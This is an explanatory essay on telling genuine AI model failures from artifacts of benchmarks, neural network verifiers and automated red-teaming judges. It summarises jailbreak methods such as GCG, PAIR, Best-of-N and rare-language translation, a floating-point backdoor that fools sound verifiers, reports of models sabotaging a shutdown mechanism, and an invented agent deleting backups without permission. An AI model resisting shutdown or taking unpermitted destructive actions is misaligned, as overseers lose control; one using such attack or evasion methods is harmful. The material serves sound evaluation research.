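# Separating genuine AI model failures from artifacts of the analysis method

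## What makes a reported failure genuine, and what makes it an artifact?

Developers and outside researchers now use software for much of their search for failures in AI models, such as wrong answers, forbidden outputs, ignored instructions and signs of deception. Verifiers look for inputs on which a neural network violates a mathematically stated property. Red-teaming pipelines attack a model with prompts designed to elicit forbidden output. Probes are small classifiers that detect a property such as deception from a model's internal activations. Automated evaluators give a model tasks and grade the results. Some of the failures these tools report are not real. A genuine failure is behaviour of the model itself that violates the stated requirement, and would still violate it if measured with a sound tool. An artifact is a reported failure, or part of one, that the test, the tool or the statistics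 produced.

Some reports mix genuine failures with artifacts. *Auditing the Audit* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) tested Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about seven billion parameters, as part of a check on five safety benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. One of them, TruthfulQA, measures whether models repeat common human falsehoods. The paper's original script let the model answer in free text, then used a regular expression (a text-matching pattern) to extract the option it had chosen. The pattern found an answer for only 44% of the questions, and the script marked the other 56% wrong.

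So the model could not have scored above 44% on that run. Li and colleagues then switched to a scorer that compares the probabilities the model assigns to the listed options, which always yields an answer. The model got 48.5% right, compared with about 25% for guessing. They also changed the question format, so the difference between the old and new scores does not measure the effect of the scorer alone. Even with the new scorer, the model got about half of the questions wrong. The reported failure was therefore partly genuine and partly an artifact, and nobody could have told from the old score how much was each.

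Other models have the same problem, but to very different degrees. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) lists how often pattern matching failed for a range of open models. On TruthfulQA, it failed on 66% of responses from the smallest EuroLLM model, which has 1.7 billion parameters, and on almost none from the 9-billion-parameter version. Some unreadable answers, however, are genuine model failures. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) describes a hand check of 500 responses in which the few that the software could not read contained contradictory answers, an answer buried in thousands of words, or one character repeated endlessly.

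### The chain behind a report

Every failure report depends on six steps. Someone states a requirement, and someone writes an input to test it. A harness, the software that gives a model its task and runs its actions, delivers the input and passes on the output. The model responds. A scorer, which may be a script, a person or a judge (a language model or trained classifier that decides whether an output counts as a failure), marks the response. Finally, an analyst turns the marks into a claim about the model. In the TruthfulQA case the error was in the scoring, but an error at any step can produce a false report.

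A task's instructions can fail to match its grading. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* mentions several tasks from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, where the agent was told to reach a certain score but had to exceed it to pass. Models that followed the instruction therefore did worse than models that ignored the stated goal.

A test input can leave out something the answer depends on. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review questions that models had apparently got wrong. One question asked for the lowest energy of a system of interacting spins, to three decimal places, without specifying which of two common conventions for the spin operators to use. The conventions give energies that differ by a factor of four, so a model that does the physics correctly is marked wrong if it uses a different convention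 from the answer key.

The same audit found that a scorer had rejected a correct formula. For the tension in a rope, the answer key had √6·P/18 and the model had written P/(3√6). These are equal, since multiplying the top and bottom of the model's answer by √6 gives the answer key's expression. The scorer gave the model zero because it compares the form of expressions.

Harness faults are harder to spot because nothing in the question or the answer looks odd. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) examined results for TAU-bench Airline, a benchmark in which an agent changes flight bookings for a simulated customer. The benchmark grades an episode only if the conversation formally ends. One general-purpose agent often sent a closing message and exited without triggering that ending, so the benchmark graded only 51% of its episodes and the harness recorded the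 rest as failures. When Liu graded the ungraded episodes under the benchmark's own rule, the agent's accuracy on tasks that involve the booking database rose from 30% to 43%.

The model itself can be a source of false reports, because its output varies from run to run. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds on 75% of its attempts will pass three in a row only about 42% of the time. A single failed attempt is therefore poor grounds for reporting that the model cannot do the task. Results can also depend on how the model is accessed. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) compared seven systems through their APIs and through their chatbot interfaces, and found that scores from the first did not reliably carry over to the second. A failure in one setting may therefore be absent from the other.

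That leaves the analyst. Before the re-grading, the general-purpose airline agent trailed an agent built for the benchmark by 13 points, and a reader could have concluded that generality costs accuracy. After it, the two tie. The analyst's mistake in such a case is to explain a gap before checking that there is one. Low physics scores invited a similar mistake on a larger scale. Of 308 apparent errors in the audit by Ansari and colleagues, the physicists attributed 194 to the benchmark's questions or answer keys, 95 to the grader and 19 to the model. (That is not the split to expect in general. For four of the six benchmarks they looked only at questions the model had failed on every attempt, and a strong model that never passes is a good sign of a broken question.)

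Even a correct score supports weaker conclusions than people tend to draw from it. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) treat inferring a capability from a score as a separate step from concluding that an agent is useful in the real world or safe to deploy. Each step can go wrong separately, so fixing one does not fix the others. They also found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 TAU-bench Airline tasks, which Liu's re-grading does not fix.

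### Three questions inside "is it real?"

People who ask whether a reported failure is real may be asking whether the behaviour occurred, whether it breaks the requirement, or whether the stated explanation is right.

This invented report describes something that happened but violated no requirement: "The support bot refused to tell a caller another customer's address." The bot did refuse, and it should have. Another invented report is wrong only in its explanation: "The agent deleted the client's backups to sabotage the migration." The agent did delete the backups without permission, but the transcript (the full record of the run) shows that it confused two folders with similar names. The deletion is a genuine failure, and the claim of sabotage is an artifact. The distinction matters to whoever has to fix the problem, because clearer folder names would not prevent sabotage.

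People tend to explain a failure by a lack of ability or by bad intent, and either explanation needs evidence beyond the failure itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) borrows a distinction from cognitive science between competence, the underlying ability, and performance, how that ability shows on a particular occasion. A child who understands that other people can hold false beliefs may still fail a test of that understanding because she doesn't understand the wording of the question. Likewise, a language model may be unable to answer in the format a test requires even though it assigns the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one.

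*DistressBench* (2026), a benchmark of replies to people in crisis, tries to measure the difference. When a model's reply failed a criterion, the researchers showed the model that reply alongside one that met the criterion and asked which was the better message to send, without revealing the criterion. In a separate condition, they disclosed the criterion and asked which reply satisfied it. Across 22 models, in 85% of failures, weighted by the importance of the criteria, the model could identify the compliant reply when given the criterion but did not judge it the better message. In only 4% could it not tell the two apart even with the criterion. An inability to recognise a good reply therefore does not explain most of these failures. The experiment does not show that the models could have written the good reply, because choosing between two finished messages is easier than composing one.

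Claims about intent have a worse record. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", in which a model covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers do not share, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The chimpanzee Nim did produce signs that suited the situation. But when the psychologist Herbert Terrace studied the recordings, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it, so the signs were not good evidence that Nim had learned language.

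Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) describe a parallel case in *Position*, in which models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism even when the prompt told them to allow the shutdown. A follow-up investigation traced much of this apparent self-preservation to ambiguous instructions and the incentive to finish the task. Gupta and colleagues therefore ask for different evidence for different claims. Counting outputs under stated conditions is enough to say what a model does. To say why, researchers need to change the incentives, the instructions or something inside the model, and see whether the behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. Similarly, *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which collects incidents from public posts, does not count a confident falsehood towards its scores unless there is evidence that it was strategic.

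One objection is that this standard is too demanding when the possible harm is catastrophic. Calls for more evidence delayed tobacco regulation long after the damage was apparent. Gupta and colleagues reply that behaviour alone can justify monitoring and further investigation, as long as nobody describes the explanation as settled. That seems right, and it is a good reason to keep the three questions separate. If an agent deletes backups, a developer can restrict it immediately and investigate the cause later.

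### The requirement and its stand-in

Nobody measures requirements such as "truthful" or "safe" directly. Evaluators rely on a test or a judge, and a model can fail that evaluation while meeting the requirement, or pass it without meeting the requirement. Psychologists call the match between the two construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines as whether a test measures the phenomenon it intends to measure. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) sets out a framework that separates a loose background concept, a precise version of that concept, the instrument and the resulting measurements. A team that skips the precise version has nothing definite to check the instrument against.

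Anthropic gives a case where the test, a stand-in for the requirement, did not match it. Its model Claude Opus 4.5, facing a flight-booking problem, found a loophole in the airline's policy. The model failed the test as written, but Anthropic judged that it had found a better solution for the customer. If the requirement is to serve the customer within the rules, the reported failure is a false alarm. An airline that wanted its agents to keep to the spirit of the policy might call it a genuine failure. Someone has to decide what the requirement is, because more careful measurement will not settle the question.

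*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes two ways a stand-in can go wrong. It can omit part of what it should cover and so miss failures there. Its results can also depend on things unrelated to the requirement, such as the layout of an answer, which is how the TruthfulQA script came to mark unreadable responses as wrong.

### Counting the errors

A false alarm, often called a "false positive", is a reported failure that is not genuine. A missed failure, or "false negative", is a genuine failure that the analysis does not report.

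| | Genuine failure | No failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags the case | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Tool does not flag it | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The tool raises 49 false alarms and misses 2 failures. Three rates describe the situation:

- The false-alarm rate is the share of failure-free cases that the tool wrongly flags: 49 out of 980, or 5%.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are genuine failures: 18 out of 67, or about 27%.
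- The base rate is the share of all cases examined that are genuine failures, whether flagged or not: 20 out of 1,000, or 2%.

Almost three quarters of the alarms here are false, even though the tool's false-alarm rate is only 5%. That rate is the share of failure-free cases that the tool flags, so it doesn't imply that 95% of the alarms are correct. When failures are rare, nearly every case is failure-free, and a small share of those cases can easily outnumber all the genuine failures. The same tool would be far more precise on a model that failed often (the calculations are in a later section).

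Artifacts also hide failures, so an analysis isn't better just because it reports fewer of them. Li and colleagues also ran CrowS-Pairs, a benchmark that pairs a stereotyped sentence with a less stereotyped one. Their original script gave Mistral-7B a score of 0.99, which appeared to show excellent fairness. But the script had loaded the stereotyped sentence of each pair as the correct answer, and the model was choosing it almost every time.

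Repairs can also hide genuine failures. One repair is to leave unreadable answers out of the score. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* excludes refusals, empty responses and answers its software cannot extract, but this affects only 71 of 102,048 responses. In the TruthfulQA case, the same approach would have removed more than half the test, along with any genuine failures in that part. The airline re-grading may hide failures too. Most of the general-purpose agent's improvement came from tasks whose solution only looks things up. The benchmark passes those tasks whenever the agent leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that did nothing would also pass. On tasks that require a change to a booking, the agent's accuracy rose only from 28% to 33%. Attributing each of this agent's results to the right cause therefore means withdrawing some of the reported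 failures and doubting some of the new passes.

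## When a formal verifier says a network is unsafe, is the counterexample real?

The benchmarks in the previous section ran a model on a fixed list of questions. A neural network verifier has the harder task of proving that a network satisfies a property for every input in a stated range. The usual property is local robustness. For example, if a network labels an image as a 7, the verifier checks whether changing every pixel by up to a small amount ε can produce an image that gets a different label. If the verifier finds such an image, it returns it as a counterexample, a specific input offered as proof that the network breaks the property.

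*An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) describes verification as a search for an input x that satisfies both P(x) and Q(N(x)), where N is the network, P is a condition on its input and Q is a condition on its output. Q is the opposite of what the developer wants, so an x that meets both conditions is a counterexample, and a proof that no such x exists proves the desired property.

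The search is hard because of the network's activation functions. Much of the work on verification deals with the ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Each ReLU has these two cases, so adding one can double the number of combinations to check. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

### Why verifiers use a looser approximation

To save time, verifiers analyse an over-approximation, a simplified version of the network whose possible outputs include all of the network's and usually some the network can't produce. If all these outputs satisfy the property, the network does too. If one violates it, the network might or might not be able to produce that output.

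Suppose a tiny network computes y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) for x between −1 and 1, and the developer wants y to be at most 1.5. The crudest approximation, interval bounds, calculates a range for each term separately. ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. This range exceeds the limit, so the property seems to fail. But y = 2 would require x to be 1 and −1 at once. The range includes this impossible value because interval bounds are calculated as if the terms were independent, although both depend on the same x.

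Splitting the range at x = 0 solves the problem. For x from 0 to 1, ReLU(−x) is 0, and for x from −1 to 0, ReLU(x) is 0. In both cases y is at most 1, so the property holds.

Modern verifiers usually start with tighter bounds than intervals, bounding each ReLU by linear functions of its input. Here the upper bounds are ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding them cancels x and gives y ≤ 1 without any splitting. These bounds are still loose, since at x = 0 they allow y = 1 while the network outputs 0. In a network with many ReLUs, such gaps can add up until the bounds are too loose to prove anything.

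A verifier can return "true", "false" or "unknown". "Unknown" means that it failed to prove the network safe but did not find it unsafe either, and people who count only the proofs treat every "unknown" as a failure. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025) ran a leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, on networks that recognize handwritten digits. For the largest network and the larger perturbation bound ε, it proved robustness for 102 of 840 images, found counterexamples for 507 and ran out of time on 231. It would be true to write that the network "could not be verified" on 738 images, but that figure includes the 231 for which the verifier established nothing either way.

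### Testing the candidate on the real network

Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement is a method for separating the network's own violations from those of the approximation. It works as a loop:

1. Build an over-approximation and try to prove the property on it. If the proof succeeds, stop, because the property holds for the network too.
2. If it fails, take an input at which the approximation violates the property, and run the real network on it.
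3. If the real network also violates the property there, report the counterexample as genuine.
4. If it doesn't, the candidate is spurious. Tighten the approximation to rule it out, and return to step 1.

In the ReLU example, the interval bounds give x = 1 or x = −1 as the candidate counterexample. The network outputs 1 at both points, which is below the limit of 1.5, so the candidate is spurious and the split at 0 removes it. If the developer's limit were 0.9 instead, the same loose bounds would give the same candidate, but it would be genuine because the network's output of 1 exceeds the limit. So a loose approximation doesn't imply that a candidate is spurious.

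A spurious candidate also doesn't rule out a real violation at another input. With the limit still at 0.9 and the straight-line bounds, which allow y = 1 at every x, the verifier might try x = 0, where the network outputs 0. An analyst who then dismissed the report as an artifact would miss the violation at x = 1. The loop has to continue until it reaches a proof or a counterexample that holds on the real network.

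The method comes from checking programs and chip designs. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) illustrates it with a traffic light that cycles from red to green to yellow. Merging green and yellow into one state, "go", makes the model smaller. The real light steps from green to yellow, so the merged model has to allow a step from "go" to "go", and it can repeat that step forever. The merged model therefore violates the requirement that the light always turns red again, although the real light satisfies it. The paper's algorithm follows the false counterexample until it no longer matches any real run, then splits the merged state at that point.

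A state can usually be split in many ways. Clarke and colleagues proved that finding the split that keeps the model smallest is NP-hard, so they used a faster rule that does well enough. They tried their method on a Fujitsu chip design of about 10,000 lines that two existing checkers had been unable to handle. After three refinements to remove false counterexamples, it found a subtle but genuine error in the design. Clarke and colleagues trace the idea of refining a model in response to false counterexamples to Robert Kurshan's earlier "localization reduction", which starts with a few relevant parts of a system, lets everything else behave arbitrarily, and adds parts back when a counterexample turns out to be false.

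Elboher and colleagues applied the loop to neural networks by merging neurons instead of states. They first rewrite the network so that each hidden neuron can only push the output in one direction, which can take up to four times as many neurons. They then merge neurons of the same kind so that the smaller network's output is never below the original's. If the smaller network stays within a limit, so does the original. If it exceeds the limit at some input, they run the original on that input to check whether it does too. If it doesn't, the counterexample is spurious, and they split a merged neuron and try again. They added this method to an existing verifier, Marabou, and tested it on networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. In most cases, the combination clearly outperformed Marabou alone.

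Most leading verifiers now keep all the neurons and split the problem into cases, as the example did at x = 0, a method called branch and bound. Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, argue that these tools waste the information in a spurious candidate when they choose what to split next. Suppose neuron A's input ranges from −2 to 18 and neuron B's from −4 to 4, both have the same effect on the output, and the spurious candidate feeds 8 into A and 0 into B. The straight-line bound on A allows 9 where the neuron outputs 8, an excess of 1. The bound on B allows 2 where the neuron outputs 0, an excess of 2. B contributes more to the false violation, so the verifier should split B, whereas a rule that splits the widest range first would pick A. On standard image benchmarks, choosing splits by their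 contribution to the false violation shortened both the search and the running time.

### A counterexample that depends on the machine

A verifier that implements the loop correctly doesn't report violations that exist only in its approximation. But its counterexamples can still be disputed, as the organisers of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) discovered in 2025.

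*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that tools earned 10 points for a correct result, whether a proof or a counterexample, and lost 150 for an incorrect one. A timeout or an "unknown" scored zero, so a guess raised a tool's expected score only if it had more than about a 94% chance of being right. These are sensible incentives for safety tools because they make "unknown" the best answer in most doubtful cases.

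For most of the problems, nobody knew the right answer in advance. When tools disagreed, the organisers accepted a reported violation only if the tool supplied a valid counterexample. This is reasonable because checking a counterexample takes one run of the network, while checking a proof can be very hard. Tools were supposed to supply the network's output along with the input, but some left it out, and others gave an output that differed from the one the organisers got with onnxruntime, a standard program for running networks. So the organisers discarded all the supplied outputs and recomputed them in onnxruntime from the inputs.

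Even then, some inputs violated the property on one machine and satisfied it on another, which the organisers had not seen in earlier years. They published results under two rules. One accepted a counterexample only if it violated the property exactly in their own environment, and the other allowed a tolerance of one millionth. Wu (2025), writing for the organisers in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, told participants that the choice of rule only swapped fifth and sixth place in the ranking. NNV beat nnenum by 796.4 points to 740.3 without the tolerance, but lost by 697.3 to 740.8 with it.

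The effect was larger than the ranking suggests. Using a tolerance of one millionth instead of zero raised the number of incorrect results, which also includes violations reported without a counterexample, from 62 to 495. For each affected tool, the increase equals the drop in its accepted proofs, so the tolerance changed the status of 433 claims that a network was safe. Of these, 382 came from SobolBox, which samples inputs and whose developer describes its "safe" verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound".

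Kaulen and colleagues don't explain the jump. The number of accepted violations is the same in both sets of results, so the jump probably didn't come from the tolerance letting in counterexamples that overturned other tools' proofs.

### How rounding changes the answer

A neural network is defined mathematically with real numbers, but a computer usually runs it with floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, and rounds the result of each operation. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) illustrates the effect with two short sums. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 because the format can't represent 2²⁴ + 1, while in 64-bit arithmetic it gives 1. The result can also depend on the order of operations. Even in 64-bit arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1.

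Most of a neural network's running time goes to adding up long lists of numbers. Graphics processors do parts of each sum in parallel, and the rounding error depends on the order in which they combine the parts. That order varies with the chip, the software library and how many inputs the machine processes together. *TAO* (2025) also attributes differences to software that fuses several operations into one and to variation in how the machine schedules its work. These differences are normally tiny, but they change a verdict when the network's output is so close to the limit that rounding pushes it over on one machine and not on another.

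Some violations exist only because of rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) examines SoftSign, an activation function that divides x by |x| + 1. In exact arithmetic, the result never decreases as x increases. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but an input of about 15.000003 gives about 0.93749994, so the program violates a property that the formula satisfies.

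This is a genuine failure if the claim is about a product that runs this code, but not if the claim is about the formula. Even in the product, a drop of less than a ten-millionth may do no harm. The same reasoning applies to the disputed counterexamples in VNN-COMP. A violation that appears on only one kind of machine is genuine only for systems deployed on that kind of machine. A useful report therefore has to name the hardware, software and numerical precision, and whoever replays the input has to match them.

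A fixed tolerance is a crude substitute for this information. It can accept an input as a counterexample just because the output comes close to the limit, even if the input satisfies the property on every machine anyone will use. *TAO*, which describes a way to check that someone else ran a network correctly, sets a separate tolerance for each type of operation, based on theoretical bounds and measured errors. A similar method would make the competition's threshold less arbitrary. Kaulen and colleagues suggest another approach, looking for counterexamples that hold across different hardware.

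### When the proof is wrong

Rounding can also hide failures. Sound verifiers prove properties of the network as a mathematical function, and Szász and colleagues show that these proofs may not hold when the network runs on a computer. They took a network that reads handwritten digits and added a neuron that computes a sum like the ones above. The result depends on the precision or order of addition, so it can act as a trigger. In some environments the network labels 98.11% of test images correctly, but in others the trigger activates a backdoor and accuracy falls to 0.11%. One of these networks, running in the same software on a graphics processor, scored 0.11% when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% when it processed them ten at a time.

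Szász and colleagues then tested ten configurations of well-known verifiers on the backdoored networks, using 100 images for each. A verifier passed only if it certified none of the images as robust. All ten failed on the backdoor triggered by a change of precision and on the hardest backdoor triggered by the order of addition, although none of the eight environments in the study activated the latter. All ten passed on the easiest order-of-addition backdoor. Verifying in exact arithmetic would not help, because the proof would still apply to the theoretical network rather than the one that runs in floating point.

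These are deliberate attacks by people who could edit the network, so they aren't evidence of how often an ordinary network fails after a verifier certifies it. But they mean that a developer who gets a network from an untrusted source can't rely on such a certificate. Szász and colleagues offer no working fix. They expect that a sound verifier would have to know the deployment environment in detail, and that the problem becomes much easier if the environment always adds numbers in the same order.

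An alternative is to verify the program that runs the network, using tools that were made for ordinary software and take rounding into account. Manino and colleagues tried eight of these tools on 912 pieces of neural network code with known answers. On average, the tools gave the correct verdict for 11% and an incorrect one for 3%, so about one in five of their verdicts was wrong. For now, they are too weak and unreliable to replace the specialised verifiers.

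Specialised verifiers have bugs too, and comparing tools doesn't always reveal them, because a false proof can go unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a case from VNN-COMP 2023. The Marabou team's tool reported that it had verified 100% of a benchmark of vision transformers, a type of image-recognition network, and no other tool could refute any of these results. The result later turned out to be unsound.

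Zhou and colleagues built a test with known answers by planting counterexamples. They trained small networks to give a wrong answer at one chosen point near an input and correct answers everywhere else nearby. The wrong answer scores only slightly higher than the correct one, because a larger margin would make the point easier to find. They attacked the networks with strong search methods and kept only the counterexamples that these searches missed. This left 206 hidden counterexamples across 26 networks. Any verifier that claims to prove the network safe in one of these cases is wrong.

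Three well-known verifiers have wrongly declared networks safe in cases with planted counterexamples. On one network with nine such cases, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each wrongly verified all nine in one of their two modes. Both tools used the same library to calculate bounds, and it mishandled a type of layer that averages neighbouring values. Because the tools shared this bug, which the developers have since fixed, their agreement was much weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. The 2023 version of Marabou wrongly verified 90% of the planted cases on one vision transformer and 100% on another. Its developers suspect the way it interacts with an external solver, but the cause remains unknown. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou did not wrongly verify any planted cases, although neither could run the vision transformers.

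VNN-COMP 2025 included a version of SoundnessBench, and the organisers plan to consider using known answers as the ground truth wherever they exist. In the longer term, they want tools to supply proofs of safety that others can check, so that both safe and unsafe verdicts would need evidence.

### When the specification is too strict

Even if the approximation, arithmetic and software cause no problems, a counterexample can be something that no expert would call a failure. Afzal and colleagues show a handwritten 0 that already looks a little like a 6. α,β-CROWN altered its pixels within the permitted amount, ε, and the network labelled the result as a 6. This violates the property as written, but a person could reasonably read the altered image as a 6 too. The developer wants a network that doesn't misread digits, and "the label never changes within ε" only approximates that requirement.

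To estimate how common such cases are, Afzal and colleagues used other classifiers in place of a human expert, nine for handwritten digits and 13 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They counted a label as acceptable if roughly 30% of the classifiers chose it. They report that 6.9% of the counterexamples for digits and 1.95% of those for photographs were false alarms by this test. Those rates match only one network for each dataset, at one value of ε. Pooling all their published counts gives 5.7% for digits and 3.4% for photographs.

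They also checked the counterexamples for one digit network by hand. The classifiers had excused 48 of 695, but 13 of those were genuine failures. Among the other 647, the hand check found another 44 that a person would accept. That makes 79 false alarms, or 11.4%. (The paper gives 12.86%, which does not fit its own counts.)

Afzal and colleagues propose changing the question the verifier answers. The classifiers first list the acceptable labels for the original image, and the verifier then searches for an altered image that the network gives a label outside that list. If the original could pass for a 1 or a 7, a label of 7 no longer counts as a violation, but a label of 8 does. An earlier proposal, affinity robustness, has an expert specify which labels may go together. With the new question, 22 of 682 counterexamples for the same digit network were false alarms (3.2%).

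They conclude that the standard property is too conservative and stops verifiers from certifying networks that experts would trust. Their counts give this conclusion only limited support. Under the new property, the verifier could prove 307 of the 993 images safe, up from 294, but the number of convincing counterexamples also rose, from 616 to 660. So for most images where the false alarm disappeared, the verifier found a genuine failure nearby once it had to look for one.

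The new property can also hide failures. If the classifiers wrongly list a label as acceptable, the verifier will not count it as a violation when the network gives that label to any image within ε. The classifiers excused 13 genuine failures in the hand check, which suggests that this is a practical risk. A developer who adopts the method would need to check the lists of labels as well as the counterexamples.

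## When an automated judge says an attack on a model worked, did it?

A researcher who doubts a verifier's counterexample can run the network on it and compare the output with the limit. Red-teaming has no equally simple check, because someone has to read the model's answer and decide whether the attack got the model to produce something forbidden, such as malware or a fake news story. One study can generate tens of thousands of answers, so researchers usually leave that decision to software.

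### From a forbidden request to a success rate

A red-teaming pipeline starts with a list of forbidden requests. An attack rewrites each request, or adds text to it, to get past the model's training to refuse. The pipeline sends the result to the model, and a judge marks the answer 1 if the attack succeeded or 0 if it failed. The attack success rate is the average of these marks, so it depends on the judge as well as the model, as Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Scanners Lie*. A different judge can produce a different rate from the same answers.

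Many attacks try each request several times. Researchers then usually count the request as a success if any try worked, so the published figure is the share of requests that succeeded, not the share of attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) complain in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that papers often don't specify which share they report.

The judge can be a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier, or a general language model prompted to grade. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers. Of these, 39 used trained classifiers, 35 used general models, 14 used refusal phrases and 13 used human annotators, often in combination. Only five papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none.

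Searching for refusal phrases takes the least computation of any judging method and is the easiest to fool. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested an attack that translates a request into a language that is rare in training data, such as Zulu or Hmong, and translates the answer back. When any answer without a refusal phrase counted as a success, the attack worked in 96% of cases. When a language model also rated how specific and convincing the answers were, the success rate was 2.7%, and the attack's rank among eight attacks fell from first to last. The researchers read the 50 final answers for one of the three models and found that 31 just translated the request back into English without answering it.

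### What people found in the flagged outputs

Trained judges are supposed to avoid such mistakes, and their developers usually report high agreement with human raters. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, checked whether that agreement survives on the outputs that attacks produce. They took 100 requests at random from HarmBench, a public benchmark of forbidden requests, and put them to four open models: Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-27B and Qwen-3-32B. They used five attack settings:

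- Direct prompting sends the request unchanged and samples several answers.
- GCG adds a string of apparently meaningless characters, optimised to make the model start its answer by agreeing.
- GCG-REINFORCE optimises the string against a judge's scores instead.
- PAIR uses a second language model to revise the request in the light of the target's answers.
- Best-of-N makes random changes to the characters of the request, up to 10,000 times, and keeps the answer that a judge scores as most harmful.

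An automated judge called StrongREJECT scored every output from 0 to 1, and people labelled only the outputs that scored above 0.5. They rated each one from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 outputs and hired labellers for another 4,272.

People rated 1,437 of these outputs harmful and 5,205 harmless, so about 78% of the outputs StrongREJECT flagged in this collection were false positives. (The paper swaps the percentages, giving 78% for harmful and 22% for harmless.) This rate depends on how many outputs came from each attack, so it doesn't apply to StrongREJECT in general.

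Schwinn and colleagues then tested four other judges: Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3. The test used a subset of 2,746 outputs, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for each pair of model and attack, so guessing would be right half the time. The judges' average accuracy was 53% or 57% (the paper gives both figures). Accuracy varied with the model under attack. On direct prompting, the HarmBench classifier correctly classified 45% of the outputs from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from Gemma-27B.

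A judge that scores harmful outputs higher than harmless ones can still have low accuracy if its threshold is in the wrong place. AUROC, the chance that a judge scores a random harmful output above a random harmless one, doesn't depend on the threshold, and guessing gives 0.5. On outputs from Llama-3.1-8B, JailJudge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 for GCG-REINFORCE to 0.64 for GCG, so no threshold would have made it reliable there.

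Schwinn and colleagues blame a mismatch between the text judges are trained on and the text they grade in red-teaming. Attacks distort the model's writing, models differ in style, and subtle propaganda is harder to recognise than explicit violence. The researchers also found that human ratings of how harmful the flagged answers were stayed roughly level as the attacks were optimised further.

### Which outputs the coin flip applies to

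The near-chance accuracies were measured only on outputs that StrongREJECT had already flagged, which excludes most plain refusals, the easiest answers to judge. Suppose an attack produces 1,000 answers, of which 900 are plain refusals that a judge always gets right and 100 are doubtful answers that it gets right 55% of the time. The judge's accuracy is 95.5% over all the answers but close to chance on the doubtful ones, so a developer and a critic could truthfully report very different figures for the same judge.

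Wan and colleagues applied eight judges to the same 1,040 answers from GCG attacks on two Llama models. The judges unanimously rejected 918 answers and unanimously accepted 10. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 answers that a human annotator counted as successes.

Still, judges sometimes do much better than guessing on the hard cases. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on 400 human-labelled answers, including refusals. The best three, one of which was the HarmBench classifier, were right 88% to 92% of the time. On a second set of 330 answers without refusals, the best judge, JADES, was right 95% of the time. A weaker judge classified 85.5% of the answers correctly, but only 64.7% of the attacks it marked as successful had actually worked.

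Leaving out refusals therefore can't fully explain the results of Schwinn and colleagues. Their selection also made the outputs harder to judge, because one judge had already mislabeled every harmless output in the set as harmful, and a second judge is more likely to mislabel such outputs too. Their results are a good guide to how far a second judge can be trusted to check outputs the first one flagged, but a poor guide to how often judges are wrong overall.

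The design also can't measure how many real failures the judge missed, because nobody labelled the answers that StrongREJECT scored below 0.5. Schwinn and colleagues left these out because nearly all of them would have been refusals, and labelling them would have used up the budget. Their study can therefore show that success rates are too high, but not whether some are also too low.

### Why many tries inflate success

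Even an accurate judge can produce a very misleading success rate if an attack gets enough tries. Let f be the judge's false-alarm rate for a single output. It correctly passes a harmless output with probability 1 − f. If N outputs are all harmless and the judge's errors are independent, it passes all of them with probability (1 − f)^N. The chance of at least one false success is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^N.

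If a judge has a false-alarm rate of 1%, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 tries is about 63% (1 − 0.99^100). A model that refused every time would appear to have given in on about 63% of requests. With the 10,000 tries that Best-of-N allows, a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 gives the same result. The lowest false-alarm rate that Mu measured on the first dataset was 5.8%, which would produce a false success on about 45% of requests after ten tries.

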